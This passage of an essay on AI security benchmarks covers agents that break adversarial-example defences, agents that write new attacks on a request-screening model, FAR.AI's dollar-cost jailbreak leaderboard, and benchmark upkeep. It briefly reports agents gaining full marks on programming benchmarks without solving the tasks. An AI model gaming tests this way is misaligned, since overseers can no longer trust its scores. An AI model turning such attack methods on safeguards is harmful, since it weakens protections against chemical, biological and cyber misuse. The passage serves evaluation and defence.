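Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones. A test with only the course defences would have missed this difference. The March version gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total as six real defences in one place and nine in another.

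Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on real code came early. The agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run, obtained usable gradients for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and repeated it in many steps on 11. Half of its 40 failures came before it had calculated any gradients, usually because it could not convert the defence's code into a suitable form. These are programming problems, and agents have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so current ones would probably break more defences.

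The training data of newer agents may also include the answers, because other researchers have already published attacks on some of these defences. In March 2025 this made little difference, since the agents' success rate barely rose even when Carlini and colleagues gave them the paper describing the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding new defences as they appear, which would renew the benchmark in the same way as the price-index proposal.

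A perfect score may be impossible because some adversarially trained models are fairly robust. The model that set the 2019 CIFAR-10 record, for example, keeps about two-thirds of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. By design, the benchmark includes few defences of this type, so the highest achievable score is probably not far below 100%.

The main attraction for leaderboard maintainers is the low cost. The agents in the March version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, or less than $300 for all 75. At these prices, a maintainer could retest every old defence whenever a better agent appeared, which would keep the scores comparable. On Robust ML, this work had to wait for volunteers.

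An agent's failure is still weak evidence that a defence is robust. The best combination left 63% of the real defences unbroken, and untidy code may often have been the reason. A success is stronger evidence that a defence fails, but Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have used a simplified version or poor settings, so it does not prove that the original defence fails. They publish logs of the agents' attempts on a website, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, so outsiders can look for such problems.

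Agents can also develop attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write new attack algorithms, test them and build on the best ones without human help. With full access to GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens requests, their attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time on requests held back for testing, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. *Claudini* argues that such automated research should be the minimum test for any new defence, a role that Croce and Hein gave AutoAttack in 2020. Unlike AutoAttack, the agents can invent a different method for each defence.

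An agent that is good at finding exploits may also exploit the benchmark itself. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents could get full marks on every task in some well-known programming benchmarks without solving the problems. They recommend isolating the agent from the answers and planting secret random values in places it has no legitimate reason to read. If one of these values turns up in the agent's work, the score can't be trusted. They also suggest spending money, for example $10,000, on a deliberate attempt to cheat a benchmark before relying on it.

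### Who does the upkeep

Research code soon stops working if nobody maintains it. To build AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 with public code and sufficiently different image defences. After a few hours' work on each, they got the defences from only 46 papers to run. The rest usually failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Old code also hindered the agents tested on the benchmark, which failed on all 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. RobustBench's model zoo spares researchers much of this trouble, but the zoo also needs maintenance.

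MLCommons gives the work of keeping its benchmark current to an organisation with written procedures. The organisation ranks the models available from one hosting company by downloads over the past month, then takes at most one per developer in each size group. This keeps the list current and prevents the organisers from favouring particular models. However, it also makes the benchmark depend on the hosting company, and two of the ten chosen models were dropped because the company changed its service before the tests were finished.

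Developers get 14 days' notice of publication. They can block the results only if a model's licence or terms of use forbid benchmarking, and none of the eight models had such a restriction.

The organisation's independence matters more when the test is secret, because outsiders have to trust the people who can see it. The report has an author at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, and a fixed selection rule and stored records make favouritism harder. Still, an audit by someone with no ties to the developers would be more convincing than a review by a member organisation.

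FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*, runs its own tests instead of waiting for developers to submit entries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of jailbreaks that reliably produce help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that worked across requests and cost less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, and Grok's weakest area cost $24.

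A cost in dollars has no upper limit, so this leaderboard can't saturate the way a percentage score does. Its estimates can still go out of date, because a cheaper attack or cheaper computing lowers the cost of breaking a model that hasn't changed. To show that a 2027 model costs more to break than the 2026 models, FAR.AI would have to retest the older models with the same new attacks.
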